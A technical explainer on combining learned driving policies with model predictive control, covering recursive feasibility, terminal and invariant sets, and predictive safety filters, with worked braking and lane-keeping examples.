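# Recursive feasibility, terminal sets and predictive safety filters for learned controllers in automated driving

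## Learned policies, predictive control and the meaning of safety

The controller in an automated car is the software that turns information about the car's position and motion into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. One kind of controller, a learned policy, is a neural network, trained by reinforcement or imitation learning, that maps the vehicle's state to a command. Another kind, model predictive control (MPC), uses a physical model of the vehicle to optimise a plan over a finite horizon at every time step, applies the plan's first input and then plans again. Learned policies can track a path more tightly than MPC, but MPC can respect explicit limits, and under the right conditions engineers can prove that it will continue to do so. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of attempts to combine the flexibility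 of machine learning with the guarantees of control theory.

### A car in its lane

Take a car that follows a lane at a constant 15 m/s (54 km/h). Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, describes it with four numbers: the lateral error e_y (metres from the path), the heading error e_ψ (the angle between car and path, in radians), the lateral velocity v_y and the yaw rate r, which is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. Together these are the state x. The only input u is the front steering angle δ. Engineers call this the lateral bicycle model, because it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Its equations are:

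```
de_y/dt = v_y + v_x·e_ψ
de_ψ/dt = r
dv_y/dt = −(2C_f + 2C_r)/(m·v_x) · v_y
          − [v_x + (2C_f·l_f − 2C_r·l_r)/(m·v_x)] · r
          + (2C_f/m) · δ
dr/dt   = −(2C_f·l_f − 2C_r·l_r)/(I_z·v_x) · v_y
          − (2C_f·l_f² + 2C_r·l_r²)/(I_z·v_x) · r
          + (2C_f·l_f/I_z) · δ
```

Here v_x is the forward speed, m the mass (1,600 kg), I_z the resistance to rotation (2,500 kg·m²), and l_f and l_r the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles (1.2 m and 1.6 m). C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses, the sideways force a tyre produces per radian of slip (80,000 N/rad each). The first two lines follow from geometry and the last two from tyre physics, assuming that force grows in proportion to slip. This assumption fails for real tyres near the limit of grip.

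A computer acts at intervals, so the controller needs a discrete-time model, one that gives the next state from the present state and input. Tatari uses steps of 0.05 s and assumes that the rates of change stay constant within each step. The result has the form x_{k+1} = A·x_k + B·u_k, where k counts the steps and A and B are fixed matrices. With the numbers above, the row for the lateral error comes to

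```
e_y(next) = e_y + 0.75·e_ψ + 0.05·v_y
```

A steering command does not affect the lateral error at the next time step. It changes the lateral velocity and yaw rate first, and the lateral error only one step later. Tatari's standard test starts the car 0.2 m off the path with a heading error of 0.05 rad, so the next lateral error is 0.2375 m whatever the controller does.

Constraints are the limits that states and inputs must obey. Tatari's car can steer by at most 0.4 rad (about 23 degrees) and change its steering by at most 0.15 rad per step. A lane adds a limit on the state, such as |e_y| ≤ 0.9 m. The usual notation for all these constraints is g(x, u) ≤ 0. The limit on the change in steering also fits this form if the state includes the previous steering command.

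### How a policy is learned

Reinforcement learning runs the network in a simulator or on a real vehicle, scores each command with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network's weights so that the expected sum of rewards rises. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced the algorithm that Tatari uses. It trains an actor, which outputs a probability distribution over commands, and a critic, which estimates the total reward to expect after a given command in a given state. The objective is

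```
maximise  Σ_k E[ reward(x_k, u_k) + τ · H(π(·|x_k)) ]
```

where π is the actor's distribution, H its entropy (a measure of randomness) and τ a temperature that sets how much randomness is worth. The entropy term keeps the actor exploring. Each update draws stored experience from memory, moves the critic's estimate towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and shifts the actor towards commands that the critic rates highly. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, later made the tuning of τ automatic. Tatari's reward is −2e_y² − e_ψ² − 0.05δ² − 0.1(change in δ)², and training runs for 150,000 steps, with each episode starting at most 0.4 m and 0.10 rad from the path. Leaving the lane is expensive under this reward, but nothing forbids it. An episode also stops once the car is more than 2 m off, and since every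 reward is zero or negative, stopping early actually spares the learner further losses, which is an awkward incentive.

Imitation learning needs no reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, records an expert's states and commands and trains a network by supervised learning to reproduce the commands. The data cover only states the expert visited, so once the network drives, its small errors can lead to states where it has no examples. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the standard bound. If the network errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, and the penalty per step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learned policy drive, asks the expert what it would have done in the states visited, adds the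 answers to the data and retrains. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the extra penalty then grows roughly in proportion to T.

At 20 commands a second, a minute of driving has T = 1,200. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound T²ε is 1,440, which is more than the worst possible cost of the whole minute, so it provides no useful guarantee. The error may grow even faster for steering, where commands are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some problems with continuous commands, the error in use exceeds the training error by a factor exponential in T, even though the system itself is stable. This result covers smooth, deterministic policies that learn only from expert data, without knowledge of the dynamics. It does not hold if the expert's trajectories are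 spread widely enough, and more complex policies, such as those that commit to several commands at a time, can also avoid the exponential growth in error.

### Why a low average hides rare states

Both training methods optimise an average, so a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps has almost no weight in the training loss. At 20 steps a second, though, that state occurs about every eight minutes.

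Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives an example from CARLA, an open driving simulator. The cloned policy's steering error on the expert's states averaged about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto had balanced the recordings by manoeuvre, but each 30-second recording consisted mostly of the approach to a junction and the exit from it, so 89% of the training windows showed straight driving. Squared error in right turns stayed at about twice the straight-road figure throughout training, and in left turns it ended at about 2.6 times that figure. These offline errors cannot establish whether the policy drives well or badly. In Kieto's runs it drove for hours, alone on the road, without a collision, though Kieto classes this as observation and not measurement.

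Open-loop evaluation compares a policy's output with a recorded human drive, while closed-loop evaluation lets the policy drive, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. Studies that measure both find that better open-loop accuracy does not reliably mean better closed-loop driving. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) reports that the planners with the best open-loop accuracy often do not drive best, and that models which differ only in their random seed can have nearly the same loss but substantially different closed-loop results. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a longer round of offline imitation gave the lowest open-loop error in its family of training variants but also added the most runs scored zero for an at-fault failure. *LaWanle* (2026) calls the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results well documented.

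### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the states, vehicle or surroundings encountered in use and those encountered in training. Published taxonomies classify it differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates, among others, changes in the input data, changes in the environment (such as when a car built for American roads is shipped to Britain) and changes in the system's own function. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests shifts in weather and city separately from shifts in how road users move. For a policy used alongside a predictive controller, it is most useful to classify shifts by what has changed, because not all of them impair the predictive controller.

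The car may be in a state unlike those in training, such as further from the path or at an unusual angle to it. This is the compounding problem described above, and it mostly affects the network. MPC does not depend on training states, so it can compute a plan from wherever the car is, as long as a plan exists and its model is still accurate there.

Worn tyres, a heavy load or rain may have changed the vehicle or the road since training. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) fine-tuned learned policies on physical cars and found that friction 30 to 39% below that of the training tracks significantly impeded adaptation. Such changes can also make driving less safe without lowering the rate at which a policy reaches its goals. *SceneFactory* (2026) compares a policy trained only on dry asphalt with one trained on varied surfaces. Both reached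 their goals about as often on moderately wet roads as on dry ones. But on wet roads, a measure of how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash rose from 50.2 to 58.7 for the dry-trained policy and fell from 37.1 to 27.8 for the other. Not all such changes are harmful. With tyres 20% less stiff than in training, Tatari's policy still tracked the path better than MPC, although the change also made MPC's model of the car wrong.

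A learned policy can also fail when other road users behave differently than they did in training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested a policy that had learned by driving among copies of itself. It caused the fewest collisions among such copies and substantially more among every other type of driver. Imitation planners show a milder form of this problem. In *CaRL* (2025), one of them scored 90 when the surrounding cars replayed recorded drives and 83 when they reacted to it, while CaRL's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, dropped only from 91.3 to 90.6. A predictive controller that has to keep clear of other cars needs a forecast of where they will go, so a change in their behavior can mislead it too.

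### The predictive control loop

MPC repeats a short cycle. It measures the current state, optimises a sequence of future inputs, applies the first of them and discards the rest, then measures again. Replanning lets it correct for whatever the model got wrong in the meantime. Write x(i|k) and u(i|k) for the state and input predicted i steps ahead of time k, and N for the horizon, the number of future steps the plan covers. The general problem is

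```
minimise over u(0|k), …, u(N−1|k):
    Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} ℓ(x(i|k), u(i|k)) + V_f(x(N|k))

subject to
    x(0|k)   = x_k                        (start from the measured state)
    x(i+1|k) = f(x(i|k), u(i|k))          (obey the model)
    g(x(i|k), u(i|k)) ≤ 0                 (obey every constraint)
    x(N|k) ∈ S_f                          (end in the terminal set)

for i = 0, …, N−1
```

The cost ℓ penalises error and effort at each step, V_f penalises the error left at the end of the plan, and f is the discrete-time model. The terminal set S_f is a set of states in which a known controller can keep the system without breaking a constraint. With a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the problem is a quadratic program (QP), which solvers handle fast enough for real-time use.

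Tatari's controller is a QP of this kind with N = 15. Its horizon is 0.75 s, or about 11 m of road at 15 m/s. It enforces both steering limits but has no terminal set and no limit on the lateral error, so the lane enters the problem only through the cost function. Many practical controllers omit parts of the general problem in this way, and their guarantees depend on which parts they keep.

### What counts as safe

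From here on, a controlled vehicle is called safe if it satisfies all state and input constraints at all future times: g(x_k, u_k) ≤ 0 for every k ≥ 0. Schoellig and colleagues stress that satisfying the constraints now is not enough. For example, suppose the lane-keeping car is 0.88 m off the path, with a heading error of 0.05 rad and no lateral velocity. It is within the 0.9 m limit, but one step later it will be 0.9175 m off the path whatever the steering angle.

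Good tracking is a different property from safety. Tatari ran the learned policy from 25 starting points with each of five training seeds. In three of these 125 runs, the car ended up more than a metre off the path. Excluding those three, the policy's typical lateral error was about 0.018 m, compared with 0.028 m for MPC. MPC had no such failures, but this was an observation rather than a guarantee, because nothing in its problem enforced a lane limit.

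In control theory, stability means that the state stays near a target or converges to it. A stable controller can always bring the car back to the centre of the lane but still cross the lane line on the way. A car that weaves gently within its lane forever is safe, even though it never converges to the centre.

Reinforcement learning researchers often use a weaker notion of safety, which requires the expected sum of a violation cost to stay within a budget. If crossing the line costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crosses once in every hundred trips meets the requirement. This may be a sensible target for some purposes, but it allows violations that the definition above rules out. Schoellig and colleagues note that plain model-free reinforcement learning, which includes soft actor-critic, has no intrinsic guarantee of either kind of safety.

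Any guarantee therefore has to come from the model-based controller, and it depends on how that controller is combined with the learned one. MPC alone is the reference case. Its guarantee rests on recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it has one at every later step. Blending applies a weighted average of the two commands, α·u_L + (1−α)·u_MPC, where u_L is the learned command, u_MPC is the MPC command and α is the weight on the learned command. A predictive safety filter applies the input closest to u_L for which a backup plan exists. A backup plan is a predicted input sequence that satisfies all constraints and brings the vehicle into the terminal set.

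## Recursive feasibility and how it is lost

A predictive controller applies the first input of a plan, so it can act only while a plan exists. Let X_N be the feasible set, the set of states from which the optimisation with horizon N has a solution. Recursive feasibility means that if x_k lies in X_N and the controller applies the first input of its plan, then x_{k+1} and every later state also lie in X_N. Grüne (2013) points out in *Nominal Model Predictive Control* that this is a stronger requirement than satisfying the constraints. The lane-keeping car 0.88 m off its path, for example, was within its limit but had no plan that would keep it there, so an optimiser that enforces the limit would return no input.

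### A braking car with a short plan

Suppose a car drives at v = 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to a = 6 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 225/12 = 18.75 m to stop. Its controller plans 1 s ahead, in N = 20 steps of 0.05 s. The only position constraint is that no predicted state may lie beyond the obstacle, and there is no terminal condition.

In 1 s of full braking the car covers 15·1 − ½·6·1² = 12 m and is still moving at 9 m/s. So for any gap of 12 m or more, the solver finds a plan that satisfies every constraint. But the car needs 18.75 m to stop, so if the gap is between 12 m and 18.75 m, it will collide just after the plan ends. At constant speed the car crosses this stretch in 0.45 s, or nine time steps, and the solver reports success at each one.

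Nothing in the problem makes the car brake in time, either. At a gap of 15 m, a plan with no braking is still feasible because it ends with the car just touching the obstacle, at 15 m/s. A cost that rewards keeping up speed will favour this plan. Even if the car brakes fully from the 15 m gap onward, the solver succeeds seven more times and fails on the eighth, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

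For a horizon of T seconds and a speed above aT, the length of this blind stretch is

```
(v − a·T)² / (2a)
```

The term in brackets is the speed remaining after T seconds of full braking. The stretch is 6.75 m at 15 m/s but 48 m at 30 m/s, so a horizon that looks adequate in town can be much too short on a motorway.

The remedy is a condition on the last state of the plan: the car must be slow enough to stop in the distance left. Call the gap d and define the margin m = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the car brakes at a rate b and covers a distance s in one step, then

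```
m(next) = m − (1 − b/a)·s
```

Full braking (b = a) keeps the margin m constant, and anything gentler reduces it. A plan can therefore end with m ≥ 0 only if it starts with m ≥ 0. At 15 m/s this requires a gap of at least 18.75 m, so the problem now becomes infeasible exactly when the car can no longer stop within the gap.

A car under this controller never gets that far at full speed. At 19 m it has a margin of 0.25 m, but a step at constant speed would use up 0.75 m, so every feasible plan begins by braking at about 4 m/s² or harder. At 18.75 m the only feasible plan is full braking.

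The course notes *Recursive feasibility* give an example in which a small change in the input limit determines whether the controller keeps finding a solution. The system has two states, which behave like a position and a velocity and must both stay between −1 and 1. It starts at position −1 with velocity 1, and the controller plans three steps ahead. With inputs of up to 0.3, the controller keeps finding a solution. With inputs of up to 0.25, the first optimisation succeeds and moves the system to position −0.10 and velocity 0.75, but the second has no solution. For this lower limit, the largest control invariant set, which is the largest set of states within which admissible inputs can always keep the system, covers about 65% of the states that satisfy the constraints. The rest lead to a violation whatever the controller does. At position −1 the highest velocity in the set is 0.975, so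 with a starting velocity of 1 a violation was already unavoidable before the first optimisation.

### The proof: reuse the old plan

Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, a survey usually cited under the name of its first author, David Mayne, set out what Grüne calls the standard framework for feasibility and stability with terminal constraints. The feasibility part rests on a simple construction. Suppose that at time k the controller has a feasible plan u(0|k), …, u(N−1|k), whose predicted states end at x(N|k) in the terminal set S_f. The controller applies u(0|k). At time k+1, drop that input from the plan, keep the rest and append one input from the terminal controller κ_f:

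```
old plan:   u(0|k), u(1|k), …, u(N−1|k)
new plan:           u(1|k), …, u(N−1|k), κ_f(x(N|k))
```

It remains to check this new plan against each constraint of the optimisation.

1. It must start from the measured state. The model predicted that u(0|k) would take the car to x(1|k). If the model is exact, the car is there now, and the new plan starts there.
2. It must obey the model. The first N−1 transitions come from the old plan, which obeyed it. The last state is f(x(N|k), κ_f(x(N|k))), which follows from the model by construction.
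3. It must satisfy g ≤ 0 at every step. The first N−1 pairs of state and input did so in the old plan. The last pair consists of a state in S_f and the terminal controller's input there, and κ_f respects the constraints everywhere in S_f.
4. It must end in the terminal set. The old plan ended in S_f, and κ_f keeps the system in S_f, so the new final state is in S_f as well.

The optimisation at k+1 therefore has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. At each step, the car's state and applied input are the first pair of a feasible plan, so the car satisfies the constraints at all times.

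In the braking example, a car 18.75 m from the obstacle and moving at 15 m/s plans 20 steps of full braking, which would leave it 6.75 m away at 9 m/s. One step later, it is 18.0075 m away at 14.7 m/s. The new plan keeps the remaining 19 steps and adds one more of full braking, so it ends 6.3075 m from the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 8.7²/12 = 6.3075 m, which is exactly the distance left.

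The proof requires the old plan to be feasible, but the plan does not have to be optimal. If a solver stops early with a suboptimal plan, the next problem still has a solution as long as that plan satisfies every constraint. The controller can even construct the new plan without optimising, and many implementations use it as the starting guess for the next optimisation.

### What the proof assumes

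The first check requires an exact model. Suppose the road is damp and full braking produces only 5 m/s². One step (0.05 s) after the car had 18.75 m left, it has 18.01 m left and is travelling at 14.75 m/s. A model that still uses 6 m/s² gives a stopping distance of 18.13 m, so the optimisation, which had a solution one step earlier, no longer has one. *Once upon a time step* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for recursive feasibility when model errors and disturbances act over one time step, and uses them to design the controller so that it still has a feasible input at the next step.

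The third check compares the old plan with the new constraints, so it requires that the constraints do not become stricter. *Model Predictive Control for Safe Autonomous Driving Applications*, by Batkovic, Zanon and Falcone, divides the constraints on a car into two groups. Actuator limits and lane boundaries are known in advance, but pedestrians and other cars are known only once the sensors detect them, and the forecast of their motion can change from one step to the next. The standard theory does not make this distinction and would require a reference path that stays clear of every road user for all time, which the paper calls clearly unrealistic for automated driving.

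The terminal set also has to be invariant under the terminal controller, meaning that the controller keeps the state in the set once the plan reaches it. For the braking car, κ_f is full braking, which preserves the margin, and the car stays where it is once it has stopped. But the set need not involve stopping. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Schuurmans, Katriniok and colleagues, 2020) gives a basic invariant set containing states in which the car ahead is at least as fast as the controlled car. A rule that brakes in proportion to the controlled car's own speed keeps the state in this set, even under the hardest braking in the paper's model of the car ahead.

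The fourth check fails under a slightly weaker assumption about the terminal set. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) require only that the terminal controller keeps the system within the constraints at all times after it enters the set. The system may leave the set again, so their optimisation can become infeasible after a feasible step. Their controller then follows the last feasible plan into the terminal set and switches to the terminal controller. With an exact model, this keeps the system safe even without recursive feasibility, but only because the controller stores that plan.

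The induction also needs a feasible start. If the car first detects the obstacle at 18 m while driving at 15 m/s, no plan exists and the theorem does not cover what follows. Kerrigan (2000) states in *Robust constraint satisfaction* that a controller can satisfy the constraints for all time if and only if the initial state lies in an invariant set. The controller is therefore correct to report infeasibility at 18 m, and only better sensors or a lower speed would have helped.

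Finally, the car must receive the plan's first input, u(0|k), unchanged. If anything downstream changes it, the car may not reach x(1|k), and the first check then fails as it does with a wrong model.

### The feasible set and the length of the horizon

The proof also shows that the feasible set X_N is control invariant, meaning that every state in X_N has an admissible input that keeps the system in X_N. Each state in X_N has a feasible plan, and the first input of that plan leads to a state that also has a feasible plan. Other admissible inputs can take the system out of X_N. For example, coasting is admissible at 18.75 m and 15 m/s, but it takes the car out of X_N immediately.

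Engineers can thus find a small invariant set by hand, and the optimiser extends it online to a larger one. With an invariant terminal set, lengthening the horizon never shrinks the feasible set, because κ_f can always extend a plan by another step. Without a terminal condition, each extra step adds constraints, so the feasible set shrinks and excludes more of the states from which a violation was already unavoidable. For the braking car at 15 m/s, the smallest gap at which the solver finds a plan is as follows.

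| Horizon | No terminal condition | Car must be at rest at the end | Car must be able to stop in the distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s (20 steps) | 12 m | no plan at any distance | 18.75 m |
| 2 s (40 steps) | 18 m | no plan at any distance | 18.75 m |
| 2.5 s (50 steps) | 18.75 m | 18.75 m | 18.75 m |

The two middle columns correspond to common practice. *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model* (Liniger and van Gool, 2020) describes long horizons as a common substitute for a terminal set, because terminal sets are hard to compute for nonlinear vehicle models, and notes that the computation can then take prohibitively long. Another popular method requires every plan to end with the car stopped. Standing still is about the simplest invariant condition, but this method also needs a long horizon to avoid interfering with normal driving. With a 1 s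 plan, the car in the example could never exceed 6 m/s, even on an empty road.

In the last column, a longer horizon does not improve safety, because the terminal condition already captures every state from which the car can stop. It can still improve the driving by letting the optimiser choose a little braking now over a lot of braking later. Grüne reports that, under the standard stability conditions, the closed-loop cost approaches the infinite-horizon optimum as N grows.

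Without a terminal condition, a sufficiently long horizon can still ensure recursive feasibility in some cases. Grüne, citing Kerrigan's thesis, states that if the feasible set stops changing once the horizon reaches some length N₀, the set for N₀ is recursively feasible. In the example, this happens at N₀ = 50 if the car never exceeds 15 m/s, but for most systems the condition is difficult to verify. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, prove a related result for stabilisable linear systems with quadratic costs and convex constraints. For any closed and bounded region strictly inside the largest control invariant set, MPC with a sufficiently long horizon stays feasible and converges to its target from every starting point in the region. The horizon needed depends on the region.

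An engineer with a finished controller can instead search for a counterexample, a state that has a plan now but none after the controller's next move. In the first version of the braking example, 12 m and 15 m/s is such a state. The only 1 s plan is full braking, and one step later the car is 11.26 m from the obstacle at 14.7 m/s, where the next plan would need 11.7 m. Löfberg automated this search for linear MPC in *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012), using Farkas' lemma and bilevel programming. By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them adds up to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. Showing that no plan exists at the next state therefore means finding the weights of that combination. Bilevel programming, in which one optimisation contains another as a constraint, restricts the search to inputs that the MPC would actually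 choose. This matters when there is no terminal set, because a cautious cost function may keep the car away from states that lead to infeasibility, while a more aggressive one drives it into them. If a complete search finds no counterexample, the controller is recursively feasible.

### Stability is a separate result

The feasibility proof does not depend on the cost. It still holds if every cost in the braking example is zero, but the optimiser may then return any safe plan. The car could stop 100 m before the obstacle and stay there forever, even if its task was to stop at a line 2 m before the obstacle.

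To prove that the car converges to its target, the standard argument adds two conditions. The cost ℓ must be zero at the target and grow with the distance from it. The terminal cost V_f must also fall by at least the cost of each step that the terminal controller takes:

```
V_f(f(x, κ_f(x))) − V_f(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, κ_f(x))     for every x in S_f
```

Shifting the old plan removes the first step's cost, ℓ(x_k, u(0|k)), and adds the cost of the appended step and the change in V_f. By the condition above, these two additions sum to at most zero, so the total cost falls by at least ℓ(x_k, u(0|k)). If the optimiser returns a plan whose cost is no higher than the shifted plan's, the total cost keeps falling for as long as the car is away from its target. The total cannot fall below zero, so ℓ must tend to zero and the car must approach the target. Convergence therefore depends on the cost of the plan,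 whereas recursive feasibility requires only that the plan be feasible.

In ordinary driving, a controller can lose its usual stability guarantee but remain recursively feasible. A lane's centre line is a convenient reference, but in general a car cannot follow it exactly, because the line's curvature may change faster than the car can respond. Batkovic and colleagues point out that the usual stability proof then no longer applies. Recursive feasibility can still hold if the terminal set remains invariant, because the checks above concern only the constraints.

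Stability is also possible without terminal conditions, but this again requires a longer horizon. Grüne's condition uses a number γ such that the optimal cost over any number of steps is at most γ times the smallest possible cost of a single step from the same state. In his formula, a constant γ of 2 requires a horizon of at least 3 steps, and a γ of 10 requires at least 23. The bound has to hold in every state that satisfies the constraints, so a feasible plan must already exist in each of them. The braking car does not meet this condition, because at 15 m/s and 1 m from the obstacle it still satisfies the constraints but has no feasible plan.

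## How terminal sets are built for a vehicle

The feasibility proof takes the terminal set S_f and the terminal controller κ_f as given. For the braking car, both came from the formula for stopping distance. Steering rarely has such a simple formula, because the car has to stay in its lane while it keeps moving and the road bends.

### Two kinds of invariance

A set that is invariant under one fixed controller is also control invariant, but the converse does not hold. In a control invariant set, the input that keeps the car inside may differ from state to state, and no explicit formula for it is required.

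A simplified lane-keeping model shows the difference. Its two states are the lateral error e and the lateral speed w, and its input is the lateral acceleration a, which may be at most 2 m/s² in either direction. With steps of 0.1 s,

```
e(next) = e + 0.1·w
w(next) = w + 0.1·a
```

The limits are |e| ≤ 0.9 m and |w| ≤ 1 m/s. A car driving at 15 m/s moves sideways at 1 m/s when it points about 4 degrees away from the lane's direction.

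The set of all states within these lane limits is not invariant in either sense, because a car 0.85 m off its path and moving outward at 1 m/s will cross the limit at the next step whatever the input.

If the car instead starts at 0.6 m, again moving outward at 1 m/s, applying a = −2 m/s² at every step takes it through 0.70, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88 m and stops its drift at 0.9 m. This state therefore belongs to a control invariant set. But the linear rule a = −e − 2w, which brings the car smoothly back to the centre from most states, gives −2.6 m/s² here. This exceeds the limit in magnitude, so no set that is invariant under the rule can contain the state.

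The proof in the previous section works with either kind of set. For a control invariant set, κ_f can be any rule that picks a suitable input in each state. Engineers often fix a linear κ_f anyway because they then have to check only one input per state, although the resulting set is smaller.

### Removing the states that cannot be kept inside

The classic way to find the largest control invariant set starts with all states that satisfy the constraints and repeatedly removes those that cannot be kept inside. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, trace it to Dimitri Bertsekas and write it as

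```
R_0 = X,     R_{i+1} = pre(R_i) ∩ X
```

where X is the set of allowed states and pre(R) contains every state from which some admissible input leads into R. If the model and constraints are linear, each R_i is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces that a computer can store as a list of linear inequalities.

In the lane-keeping example, R_0 is a rectangle. A state remains after the first iteration if some a gives |e + 0.1w| ≤ 0.9 and |w + 0.1a| ≤ 1. The first condition does not involve a, and a = 0 always satisfies the second, so R_1 is the part of the rectangle where |e + 0.1w| ≤ 0.9. This cuts off two thin triangles, one of them with corners at (0.9, 0), (0.9, 1) and (0.8, 1), which together make up 2.8% of the rectangle's area.

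R_1 is not yet control invariant. The state (0.8, 1) survived, but the best it can reach in one step is (0.9, 0.8), which lies in the triangle just removed. The second iteration therefore asks for an input that leads into R_1. For a car moving outward the best choice is a = −2, and the new condition is e + 0.2w ≤ 0.92. Three more iterations add

```
e + 0.3·w ≤ 0.96
e + 0.4·w ≤ 1.02
e + 0.5·w ≤ 1.10
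```

with mirror images for the other side of the lane. A sixth would add e + 0.6w ≤ 1.20, but every remaining state already satisfies this, because w is at most 1. The iteration has stopped, and R_5 is the largest control invariant set. It covers 94% of the original rectangle. The same procedure with the input fixed at a = −e − 2w leaves 87%, and most of the difference consists of states in which the rule demands more than 2 m/s².

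The iteration does not always stop. Rungger and Tabuada note that it generally does not for a controllable linear system without disturbances whose constraints are polytopes (bounded polyhedra) around the origin, which is one of the most popular settings. Stopping early is unsafe because each intermediate set is too large and still contains states like (0.8, 1). In that setting, an engineer can instead start from the origin alone and repeatedly add the states that can reach the current set in one step. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) confirms that each set in this growing sequence is control invariant, so the engineer can stop at any point and use the result. For a fixed controller, *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) gives relatively mild conditions under which the shrinking iteration ends after finitely many steps.

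Computation time can also be a problem. For constraints made up of several polytopes, Rungger and Tabuada show that computation can grow exponentially with the number of iterations in the worst case. It can still be feasible for high-dimensional models, though. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) treats a lane-keeping car whose steering responds ten steps late and whose controller has a preview of the road eight steps ahead. Storing the delayed commands and the previewed road brings the model to 22 dimensions, and the method computed its largest invariant set in 249 s.

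In *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping*, Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use a polyhedral terminal set with a four-state steering model at constant speed. They measure the state as a deviation from steady cornering, so their guarantee holds only while the road's curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend) stays the same. When the curvature changes, the controller resets its reference and temporarily softens the constraints. They judged that treating curvature as an unknown disturbance instead would make the controller extremely conservative and severely limit its speed.

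The polyhedral method also depends on the linear model. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes control invariant sets as extremely challenging to compute for nonlinear systems in general. They can be approximated numerically, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that the approximations are generally not invariant. A common workaround adds a slack variable, a penalised amount by which the optimiser may break the terminal constraint. The solver then keeps returning plans, but nothing guarantees that the car can continue safely after a plan ends.

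### One ellipsoid for 21 curvatures

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) needed a terminal set for a miniature race car driven near its limits, where tyre force no longer grows in proportion to slip. Their model has five states (lateral error, heading error, forward speed, lateral speed and yaw rate) and takes the track's curvature c as a parameter.

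For each curvature c there is a steady state in which the car follows the centre line at constant speed. The car's heading, lateral speed, yaw rate, and steering and motor commands in this state all depend on c. Tearle and colleagues compute the steady state for 21 equally spaced curvatures from −2.5 to 2.5 per metre (bends as tight as 0.4 m in radius) and linearise the model around each. This gives 21 pairs of matrices A_i and B_i, which describe how small deviations x̄ from the steady state evolve.

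They then look for one feedback gain K and one matrix P that work for all 21 linear models. The terminal controller adds K·x̄ to the steady command, and the terminal set is the ellipsoid x̄ᵀPx̄ ≤ 1. The central condition is

```
(A_i + B_i·K)ᵀ · P · (A_i + B_i·K) − P  ≤  −(Q + Kᵀ·R·K)      for i = 1, …, 21
```

The inequality means that x̄ᵀPx̄ falls at every step by at least the amount the right-hand side specifies, which makes it a Lyapunov function. Once it is below 1 it cannot rise above 1, so the linearised car stays in the ellipsoid. The matrices Q and R set a margin meant to absorb the linearisation error. Further conditions keep the whole ellipsoid within the track limits and the terminal controller within the input limits.

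This condition contains products of K and P, which make a direct search difficult. The standard substitution E = P⁻¹, Y = KE turns the problem into a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. The program maximises the volume of the ellipsoid by maximising the logarithm of the determinant of E.

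So far the result covers only linear models at 21 curvatures. To check the nonlinear model at every curvature in the range, Tearle and colleagues use a second optimisation to search for a state in the ellipsoid and a curvature that maximise x̄ᵀPx̄ one step later. A value above 1 would mean that the car had left the set, and they would then shrink the ellipsoid and search again. They ran the search from 1,000 random starting points, and the value never exceeded 1.

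A search that finds no violation is good evidence of invariance but not a proof. The search problem is not convex, so a solver converges to the nearest local maximum and may miss a higher one. If only one start in a thousand led to a violation, 1,000 independent random starts would all miss it with a probability of 37%. A proof would need an upper bound on the maximum over the whole set.

The more serious gap is that the ellipsoid is centred on the steady state, which moves when the road's curvature changes. Suppose a full-size car at 15 m/s passes from a straight into a bend with a radius of 100 m. Its steady yaw rate jumps from 0 to 0.15 rad/s. If the set allows yaw-rate deviations of up to 0.3 rad/s and the controller removes a tenth of the deviation per step, a car at −0.3 rad/s on the straight reaches −0.27 rad/s one step later. Its deviation from the bend's steady state is then −0.42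 rad/s, well outside the set.

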